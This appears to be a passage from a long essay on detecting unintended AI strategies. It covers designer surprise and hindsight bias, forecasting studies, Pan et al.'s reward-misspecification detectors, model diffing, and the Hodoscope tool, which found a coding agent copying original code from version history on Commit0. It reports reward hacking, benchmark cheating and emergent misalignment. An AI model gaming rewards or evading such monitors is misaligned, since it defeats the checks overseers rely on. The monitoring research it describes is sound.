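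The rewards were a poor guide even to whether the agents had learned anything, because when two teams improve together, one team's gains can hide the other's. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues also tracked how much the objects moved, but surfing only slightly increased the movement of boxes. They noted that total movement does not show direction, and that designing good enough measurements would become difficult and costly in larger environments.

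Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, asked Quanta Magazine whether anyone should be surprised by the results, given the strategies that AI systems had already invented for the video games Dota and StarCraft. He questioned whether the methods were new. Someone can reasonably expect agents to invent strange strategies in general without predicting that these particular agents will ride on boxes.

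### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

When a program makes a surprising but good move, people may want to know what it has learned that they haven't. Researchers have studied this mainly with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal activity. The match may be weaker in layers closer to a network's final decision. In a different chess program that plays at grandmaster level, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones.

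Schut and colleagues looked for what was left over, the concepts that AlphaZero used and human players did not. They first collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the two. Formally, a concept is a list of numbers v that solves

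minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a rejected line. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v. Keeping it small makes most of them zero, so that the concept contains as little as possible that is irrelevant.

This produced many candidate concepts, including some that described only a single position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn them. This version chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

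They then measured novelty. They used the network's activity on grandmasters' games to build one set of basic directions, and its activity on AlphaZero's own games to build another. The novelty of a concept is

novelty = error in rebuilding v from the human set − error in rebuilding v from the AlphaZero set

with the same number of directions from each set. They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed a further 27.1% of the remaining candidates. The measure avoids asking people whether an idea feels new. But it depends on how AlphaZero's network represents human games, so a human idea that the network represents badly could look newer than it is.

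In one of the resulting positions, most players would continue attacking the enemy king with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to begin slowly regrouping on the other side of the board, the only plan that kept its advantage. In another, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so the seemingly pointless detour made possible a queen sacrifice several moves later that would otherwise have lost.

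Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Of the 13 concepts, results improved for eight, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

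These results are encouraging but far from conclusive. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have differed in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves, although top players do that anyway. A comparison group that studied equally strange positions unrelated to the concepts would have helped rule this out. The study reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, the mixture of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the average gain less certain.

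The grandmasters called some of the ideas "clever" and "very nice", but also "not natural". They could appreciate a strange plan because they could see that it led to a better position, and everyone agrees that the goal is to win. The method searches for ideas that are useful to the program, new to people and possible to learn, but it does not test whether anyone wants the result. Applied to the boat in CoastRunners, it might well extract a concept of circling in the lagoon that another agent could learn quickly, and the designers would still have to reject it themselves.

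## How strong the evidence from surprise is

Surprise led the hide-and-seek team to a real fault in their simulator, but it misled the commentator who took move 37 for a mistake. Anyone who treats a designer's surprise as evidence of an unintended strategy is relying on four premises:

1. Designers have expectations definite enough for behaviour to violate them.
2. Unintended strategies violate those expectations more often than intended ones do.
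3. Somebody notices the violation.
4. Whoever notices it reports it.

### Objections and replies

People who train a large model often have only a vague idea of what it will do, so they are hard to surprise. But even a vague expectation can rule out some behaviour. OpenAI's researchers assumed the boat would race, even though they could not have predicted its exact route.

Good strategies can surprise people too, as they did in backgammon and Go, but the premise is only that unintended strategies do so more often. This is plausible because designers mostly imagine the behaviour they want, so behaviour they didn't imagine is more likely to be unwelcome.

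There is some evidence that people expect what they asked for. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 members of the public wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, then predicted its traits before talking to it. The researchers compared these predictions with scores calculated from the model's internal activity. The predictions correlated with the scores but were, on average, too high or too low for 11 of the 15 traits analysed. People overestimated their chatbots' honesty and empathy and underestimated their sycophancy, or readiness to flatter and agree. If designers make the same mistake, their surprises will tend to be unpleasant. However, the scores did not come from actual conversations, and the way the researchers converted people's ratings may have exaggerated the errors.

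Designers may miss a violation because they often read only the final scores. An exploit usually raises the score, so a designer who investigates only disappointing results will tend to overlook exploits. Watching a random sample of runs helps because it includes runs that gave no reason for suspicion.

A designer who notices a surprising behaviour may still not report it, out of embarrassment or because it seems obvious by the time they write up the work. Some warnings are lost this way, but whether the remaining ones become less reliable depends on which surprises people leave out.

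### A worked example

Suppose a system shows 1,000 behaviours, of which 20 are unintended. The designer is surprised by 60% of the unintended behaviours and 10% of the other 980. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Surprising | Not surprising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

The designer is surprised by 12 unintended behaviours and 98 intended ones, so the probability that a surprising behaviour is unintended is 12/110, or about 11%. This is more than five times the base rate of 2%, but a surprising behaviour is still probably intended. The designer also misses 8 of the 20 unintended behaviours because they are not surprising.

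Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after surprise = odds before × (rate of surprise at unintended behaviour / rate at acceptable behaviour)

The odds start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying them by the ratio of the two rates, 60/10 or 6, gives 6 to 49, which is again a probability of about 11%. Because surprise shifts the odds by this ratio, a designer who is surprised by nearly every exploit may still learn little from surprise if good behaviour often surprises them too.

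Whether an 11% chance justifies an investigation depends on how much work the investigation takes. A designer who checks the 110 surprising behaviours finds 12 unintended ones, whereas they would expect to find about two by checking 110 behaviours at random. The checks are well worth doing if each one means watching a boat for a minute, but less so if each one means months of work on a circuit like Thompson's.

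A lack of surprise is only slightly reassuring. Of the 890 unsurprising behaviours, 8 are unintended, or about 0.9%. This is less than half the base rate of 2%, but that rate was already low.

Now suppose half of all surprises go unreported at random. The designer's colleagues hear about 6 unintended behaviours and 49 acceptable ones. The probability that a reported surprise is unintended is still 11% (6/55), but the colleagues now don't hear about 14 of the 20 unintended behaviours.

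Selective reporting, by contrast, changes how likely a reported behaviour is to be unintended. If people report 9 of the 12 unintended behaviours but only 24 of the 98 acceptable ones, the probability rises to 9/33, or 27%. If embarrassment leads them to report only 3 of the 12 along with 49 of the 98, it falls to 3/52, or about 6%. Someone who sees only the reports can't tell which has happened.

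### When colleagues are surprised too

A surprised designer might ask a colleague for a second opinion. If the colleague is also surprised, and the two judge independently with the same rates of surprise, the ratio of 6 applies twice. The odds that the behaviour is unintended rise to 36 to 49, a probability of about 42%.

But colleagues often share the same training and assumptions. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) includes a test of 15 experts who predicted the results of experiments comparing versions of web pages. They were right 48.5% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, and a majority vote among them got 24 of 50 right. Yet they agreed strongly with one another. Their judgements had a correlation ρ of 0.54, and a standard formula for the effective number of independent judges among n people gives

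n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8

The 15 experts were therefore equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Web pages are very different from AI strategies, but the same arithmetic applies to any team whose members share expectations. If two designers always find the same things surprising, the second one's surprise adds no evidence and the probability stays at 11%. Asking someone with a different background would probably be more useful.

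### More inventive systems

As systems become more capable, they are likely to find more good strategies that nobody expected. Here is how the example changes under various assumptions, starting with the original case:

| Unintended behaviours per 1,000 | Share of these that surprise | Share of acceptable behaviours that surprise | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that a surprising behaviour is unintended |
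|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 10% | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| 20 | 60% | 30% | 12 | 294 | 4% |
| 20 | 60% | 60% | 12 | 588 | 2% |
| 20 | 90% | 30% | 18 | 294 | 6% |
| 200 | 60% | 10% | 120 | 80 | 60% |

If acceptable behaviour surprises the designer 30% of the time, the designer has to investigate 306 cases to find the same 12 problems. At 60%, surprise is useless as evidence, because the probability that a surprising behaviour is unintended is back to the base rate of 2%. Catching 90% of unintended behaviours doesn't make up for the extra false alarms, since acceptable behaviours are so much more common.

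This may be too pessimistic, because people get used to inventive systems. Backgammon players stopped finding TD-Gammon's opening moves strange once they had adopted them, and a designer who has seen many odd but harmless strategies may learn to ignore similar ones. But familiarity can also make exploits less surprising. If it reduces surprise at harmless strategies and exploits by the same proportion, a surprise is still equally strong evidence of an exploit, but the designer misses more exploits.

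When unintended behaviour is common, surprise is much stronger evidence. With 200 unintended behaviours in 1,000, a surprising behaviour is more likely than not to be unintended, even though the designer is no better at telling intended from unintended behaviour than in the original case. A base rate this high is plausible, since violations were even more common among the customer service successes that Cao and colleagues inspected. But the designer would miss 80 of the unintended behaviours, and would need to inspect a sample of runs to learn that the base rate was high.

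### How people misremember what they expected

All these calculations assume that designers know when they have been surprised. Psychologists have found that people who learn an outcome tend to overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand, a tendency called hindsight bias. More than 800 papers had been published on it by the time Roese and Vohs (2012) reviewed the research in *Hindsight Bias*.

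In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events. One described a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Some students judged the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same description with an extra sentence saying which outcome had happened. Each group was told a different outcome, so most were told a false one.

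Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. The effect was still 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered, and the effect was 8.7 points. So people could not set aside what they knew, either when answering for themselves or when guessing others' answers.

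The study in *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) is closer to a designer's situation because its participants had made real predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students in Israel estimated the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes for each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Some time after the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to remember those probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten.

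For events they believed had happened, most students' errors made their old predictions look better. This was true of 67% of students after about two weeks and 84% after three months or more. The bias was weaker for events they believed had not happened.

Fischhoff and Beyth also calculated how this affected surprise. Judged by their original estimates, the students had met many surprises. They believed that 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. Judged by the estimates they remembered making, hardly any event they had thought unlikely had happened.

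Misremembering their predictions could stop people from learning. Fischhoff and Beyth imagined someone who gives an event a 30% chance, is unprepared when it happens, and later remembers having given it 50%. They resolve to prepare for 50% events, and are then caught out by the next 30% event. A designer who wrongly remembers having thought an exploit fairly likely could make the same mistake, and conclude that their judgement was sound but they forgot to act on it.

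Making a prediction did little to protect students from the bias. Other students, who made no predictions before the trips and afterwards had to say what they would have predicted, showed roughly the same bias. So designers should write down their expectations before a test and check the record afterwards, because they can't rely on memory.

### How well the findings hold up

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 study. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed. One of the failures was a 2025 study whose researchers fixed their methods in advance and concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well.

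Other evidence supports the more relevant claim that people misremember their own predictions. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, reproduced this effect and the effect on people who had made no prediction. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* also found that participants' remembered predictions shifted towards what had happened. But participants rated the outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand, so someone can misremember a prediction without feeling that they knew the outcome all along.

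Hindsight bias also affects researchers when they judge experiments. In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff studied how knowing the result of an experiment affects how people judge it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication with 608 participants and a moderate average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

The bias also affects people who investigate failures. The Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999), part of the CIA, applied Fischhoff's work to intelligence failures and warned that overseers tend to think analysts should have foreseen events that were unforeseeable at the time. Warning people about the bias had not cured it, so the centre suggested asking whether the opposite outcome would have been surprising. OpenAI's researchers could ask whether they would have been surprised if the boat had finished the race. They presumably wouldn't have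 been, which would remind them that they had expected it to finish.

### The emergent misalignment survey

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and co-authors reported that language models given further training on insecure computer code began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. They called the result emergent misalignment, and a dispute arose over whether it was surprising. Later that year, Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London had produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and text about extreme sports.

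Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results, and those researchers did not expect them. After publication, some people on Twitter replied that the results were obvious. One argued that if you train a model to undermine human interests in a narrow area, the problem will fairly obviously spread. Evans answered by pointing to the survey. Zvi Mowshowitz, who describes the exchange in *On Emergent Misalignment*, thought most of these people were misreporting what they had believed before.

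That is quite likely, given the experiments on hindsight, but the survey can't prove it about any individual. The people on Twitter may not have been in the survey, and some of them may really have expected the result. A dated prediction would have settled whether they did. Researchers also still disagree about the cause, which counts against the claim that the result was obvious. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still an open question why such narrow training has such broad effects.

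The survey matters because it recorded people's expectations before hindsight could change them. It shows that the surprise was not limited to the team, whose members might have missed something obvious to other researchers.

### How accurate recorded predictions are

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared people's predictions with what AI systems did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4, an OpenAI model, would answer follow-up questions. After they read the model's explanations of its earlier answers, their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Reading an explanation may therefore make someone more surprised by the next odd answer, even though their predictions are hardly more accurate.

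Specialists are not always better forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some with help from language models and some with only the internet. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

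| | Median prediction, all forecasters | Median prediction, superforecasters | Median prediction, virologists | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who complete the core tasks with AI and the internet | 27% | 16% | 40% | 5.2% |
| Novices who complete the core tasks with the internet only | 12% | 8% | 30% | 6.6% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, and their forecasts were the furthest from the result, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. The median forecast was too high in all three groups, so asking one more expert would probably not have corrected the error. The result surprised most forecasters because the models were less useful than they expected. There was no sign that the models had an unintended strategy, so a designer who treated this surprise as a warning of one would have raised a false alarm.

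Experts also struggle to predict the results of AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 experts judged which of two research ideas would perform better on a set of tests. In language research they were right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A language model trained for the task, with a tool for finding papers, scored 64.4%. If experts' expectations are no better than guesses, a result that contradicts them is weak evidence about the system.

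These studies tested people on outcomes or individual answers, not on the strategies behind them, so their error rates can't be used directly in the worked example. But they do show that informed people are often wrong about AI systems that are doing nothing improper, so the 10% rate of surprise at acceptable behaviour may be too low in some fields.

Large surprises need particular care, as a study of AI forecasters illustrates. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how much 269 proposed changes would improve or worsen machine-learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimated large changes. When the actual change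 was 2 units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average.

But this would happen even to a forecaster whose predictions were right on average. The largest results are usually large partly because of luck or details that nobody could have predicted, so anyone who picks them out afterwards will find that the forecasts were too small. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too large. Designers who pick out the most surprising results from a year are selecting in the same way, so those cases alone don't show that their expectations were biased.

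### What to write down before a test

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before they collect data, as many already do for experiments on people. A designer could do something similar on a single page, listing the kinds of behaviour they expect, the probability of each, and the kinds they would reject. They should write down the rejections before seeing any results, since a high score may make a doubtful strategy look more acceptable.

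Experiments on AI agents take a fraction of the time and money of experiments on people, which makes cheating easier. A researcher can run an experiment privately, see the result, and then claim to have predicted it. An automatic log of every run would make this harder to hide.

Designers could also get forecasts from AI systems. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether such systems could predict emergent misalignment before the training that would cause it. They wrote more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would noticeably increase a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy. For each question, the forecaster had access to examples from the dataset, a definition of the failure, and a description of the model, including how often it already failed that way. To find the answers, they trained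 the models and then tested them on multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option.

Chen and colleagues scored each forecaster on how often it gave a higher probability to a case in which the failure increased than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster that scored 0.80. It uses an AI system to inspect the dataset and a simple formula to combine the findings with other information, including how often that kind of failure had appeared in earlier training runs.

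The failure increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster that always predicted no problem would have been right 78% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore also used a test set in which half the cases were failures, and their forecaster got about 70% of those right. That accuracy is good enough to help a designer decide which datasets to examine first, but not to replace testing the trained model.

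Every question was about a failure named in advance, so the forecasters never had to anticipate a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving some kinds of failure out of a forecaster's training to see whether it can still recognise the datasets that cause them.

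## Comparing behaviour with a reference to find what nobody listed

A designer can look for failures that nobody has named in advance by comparing a system with a reference, which may be a trusted policy, another model or a collection of ordinary runs. A computer measures where the two behave differently, and a person looks at the differences.

The calculation can cover tens of thousands of actions, and hindsight can't distort it. But it judges what is odd by comparing the system with the reference rather than with what a designer expected, and the reference's own behaviour may be flawed.

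### Sudden changes as agents grow more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, proposed looking for reward hacking in this way after finding that it could appear with little warning. They trained agents in four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. Each had a "true" reward, representing what a designer would want, and one or more proxy rewards that resembled it. The agents trained only on the proxies.

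Some of the nine proxies included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly. Others measured a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time, and one measured speed on only part of the road.

Pan and colleagues then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. They also tried longer training, finer control over actions and better observations. More capable agents tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell suddenly, as the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions.

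In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a slip road. The agent drives a few of the cars, and a program that imitates human drivers controls the rest. The designer wants short commutes but rewards the agent for a proxy, average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the slip road so that nobody on the highway had to brake. This raised the average speed because the highway cars far outnumbered the stopped ones, but the people in the stopped cars remained stuck on the slip road.

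The COVID example is more debatable. The proxy left out political cost, and the larger networks imposed restrictions before obvious signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Some people would prefer that policy, and it counts as a failure only because the true reward penalises the unrest it might cause.

A designer who extrapolated the trend in true reward with network size would not have predicted these drops. Checking beforehand that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated would not have helped much either, because they were in most of the cases where hacking occurred.

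### Polynomaly

Outside a simulation, designers can rarely measure the true reward. Pan and colleagues therefore set a task called Polynomaly, in which a detector labels a policy as acceptable or problematic without seeing its true reward. The detector gets one trusted policy for comparison, a small or medium-sized network that people have checked and found to perform acceptably, though not as well as possible. One of the researchers produced the correct answers by labelling each policy by its true reward, leaving out the ambiguous ones. That gave 74 policies in five sets, 38 of them problematic.

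Their detectors compare actions. The unknown policy runs, and at regular intervals the detector calculates two probability distributions. P gives the probability of each action under the unknown policy, and Q gives the probability of each action if the trusted policy were in the same situation. It is as if a careful driver sat beside an unfamiliar one and kept noting what they would have done instead. Pan and colleagues measured the distance between P and Q in two ways:

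M = ½ (P + Q)

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Hellinger distance = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)²

The sum is over the possible actions. Unlike KL divergence, both measures are symmetrical and have a maximum. Suppose the trusted policy would accelerate with probability 0.9 and stop with probability 0.1, while the unknown policy would accelerate with probability 0.1 and stop with probability 0.9. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then about 0.53 bits and the Hellinger distance is 0.4. Both would be 0 if the policies agreed exactly and 1 if they had no action in common.

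The detector turns these distances into one anomaly score per policy by taking either their mean or their range over the run. The table shows the AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen problematic policy got a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one (guessing gives 50%).

| Simulation and fault in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
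|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commuting time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

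Every detector scored below 60% on at least one set. The two that used averages did little better than guessing when speed replaced commuting time, the case where cars stopped on the slip road.

The sets are also very small. With 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, there are only 21 pairs, so 81.0% means 17 of 21. Pan and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. All three detectors scored 0.824 on the first set, as would a detector that flagged all ten policies. About half the policies were problematic, a much higher share than most designers would expect to face.

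A more basic difficulty is that distance from the trusted policy doesn't show whether a policy is better or worse. The trusted policy was deliberately mediocre, so an excellent policy would differ from it too, just as move 37 differed from ordinary human play. Designers can subtract such a distance from the reward during training, but Pan and colleagues used it only for detection. They warned that a detector used in training would have to keep working against a policy that was learning to evade it.

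### From single actions to kinds of behaviour

Most later work compares language models, and it has moved away from individual actions. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) show why in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They tried a close equivalent of Pan's method, using KL divergence to find the tokens (words or parts of words) on which two models disagreed most. The disagreements it found were mostly about formatting.

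Kempf and colleagues got more useful results by having a language model describe how two models' answers to the same prompt differed. They grouped similar descriptions and turned each group into a hypothesis about the two models. This kind of comparison is called model diffing. They compared an ordinary model with a copy trained on risky financial advice, using 1,000 prompts from real conversations. One hypothesis was that the copy gave harmful advice, although this showed up in only 3.4% of the test cases. Another was that the copy's answers were much shorter, and they averaged 68 tokens against 496. Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer one used tables in 13.9% of its answers and the older one in 0.7%, a change nobody had documented.

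They also compared a model with a copy trained to assume its user was a woman. Neither this method nor a rival one detected the assumption. The copy never stated it in the answers they collected, so comparing those answers could not have revealed it.

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) applied Pan's idea of anomaly detection to coding agents. They used a language model to generate 517 trajectories, about half of which contained a reward hack, and had three software engineers check them. They then asked several language models to find the hacks, either one trajectory at a time or in groups of up to ten.

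The best model, GPT-5.2, had an averaged F1 score of 45% on single trajectories and 63% on groups, which is not the same as the share of hacks caught. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on an evenly divided set, so 45% is poor and 63% is only moderately good. The models were also better at naming the type of hack when 90% of the group was honest than when 25% was. That makes sense if they used the honest runs as the reference, because a group of mostly hacks gives a misleading idea of what is normal.

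### How Hodoscope works

Hodoscope, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, is the most complete attempt so far to find misbehaviour by comparison. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) describe it as unsupervised monitoring because nobody has to say in advance what counts as misbehaviour. The user supplies at least two groups of runs, such as runs from several models on the same test or from one model under different conditions. No group has to be trusted, since each is compared with all the others.

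The tool works in six steps:

1. *Summarise.* It splits each trajectory into actions, such as a single use of a tool. A language model then writes two short lines about each action, saying what the agent did and apparently why. The instructions tell it to omit the names of files and projects, and to say so if the action failed.
2. *Embed.* Another model converts each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists.
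3. *Project.* A standard technique called t-SNE places every summary as a point on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
4. *Estimate densities.* For each group, the program replaces every point with a small smooth hill and adds the hills up. The resulting height at any place on the map is the density of that group's actions there.
5. *Subtract.* It compares each group's density with the average density of the other groups.
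6. *Rank.* It puts the group's actions in order for a person to read.

The subtraction uses this formula:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ f_g′(p)

Here f_g(p) is the density of group g at a point p on the map, K is the number of groups, and the sum runs over every group g′ other than g. Suppose three models have densities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01 at some point. The average of the other two is 0.03, so the first model's difference is 0.27. The map shows positive differences in red and negative ones in blue. Each group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so a model does not look distinctive just because it has more runs.

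The reading order comes from a second formula:

score = w(Δ_g) × distance to the nearest action already chosen

The weight w is larger where the group is more distinctive. The first action chosen is the one with the greatest weight. After that, the distance term spreads out the choices so that the reader doesn't get twenty near-copies of the same action.

The clusters on the map come from the runs, not from classes a designer listed beforehand. However, the instructions for the summaries still determine which differences the summaries keep. Leaving out file names correctly makes "read some lines from a source file" look the same in every project, but it might also make opening a file of answers look like opening any other file.

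Most of the cost comes from writing the summaries. Zhong and colleagues spent about $35 on 11,855 actions.

### The flaw in Commit0

The Commit0 benchmark tests whether an agent can rebuild real software projects after most of their code has been removed. OpenHands, which develops open-source coding agents, uses it in a public ranking of models. Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to analyse runs from 15 models. On the map for MiniMax-M2.5, they noticed a cluster of actions that read the project's version history. The agent had been copying the original code, which was still in that history.

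They reported the flaw, which nobody had known about, and OpenHands repaired the benchmark and ran it again. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, published the scores and running times before and after the repair:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
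| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The result for MiniMax-M2.5 is convincing. The model lost more than half its score and took nearly four times as long, as one would expect if copying had made it fast.

The evidence about the other models is weaker. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from 8 solved tasks to 3, and each of the other four lost just two. A model could lose two tasks by chance on a retest, and the table lists only the models that Zhong and colleagues consider affected. Neubig thinks the smaller falls suggest that those models also did some copying. This is plausible, but someone would have to read those models' runs to confirm it.

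Neubig also defended MiniMax-M2.5, writing that the benchmark was at fault, not the model. Either way, the strategy was unintended, because the test was meant to measure how well models write code.

Zhong and colleagues also used Hodoscope to look for two problems that people already knew about. One was in ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They compared GPT-5's runs on these tasks with its runs on the solvable originals, and the map showed several separate kinds of cheating. The other was a similar flaw involving version history in an early evaluation of the model IQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. Each of the three investigations took them less than ten minutes and no more than 12 actions. But Zhong and Raghunathan had an advantage over typical readers, because they had helped create ImpossibleBench and knew what cheating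 on it looked like.

### How much reading it saves

To measure how much reading the tool saves, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules that identify clear cases of misbehaviour, then counted how many actions a reader would examine before reaching one. They repeated this ten times on random halves of the data. They also removed parts of the tool to see which mattered. The table gives the average position of the first clear case.

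| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any use of density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A standard clustering method (HDBSCAN) | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that Hodoscope reduces the amount someone has to read by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with a random order. The factor of 6 is for Commit0, where the reader had only five fewer actions to read. About 17% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions there broke the rule, so anyone reading a handful at random would probably have found one. People seem to have missed the flaw mainly because they weren't reading the runs.

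The second row is the most informative because it tests the central idea of comparing groups. Without the comparison, the tool favours actions that are common within the group. That worked just as well on Commit0 and nearly as well on SWE-bench, where the misbehaviour was frequent enough to form a dense cluster by itself. The comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where about 1% of actions broke the rule, and the results without it varied greatly between repeats. So the evidence for comparing groups comes mostly from one of the three tests, though that test is the most like the situation a designer worries about.

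Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, perhaps because actions would otherwise have clustered by project instead of by purpose. Choosing points from across the map without regard to density did worse than a random order in all three tests, because isolated points are usually harmless oddities. HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope, even though Zhong and colleagues used the correct answers to choose its settings. HDBSCAN can pick out actions that are unlike those of other groups, but it can't tell a single odd action from a repeated one.

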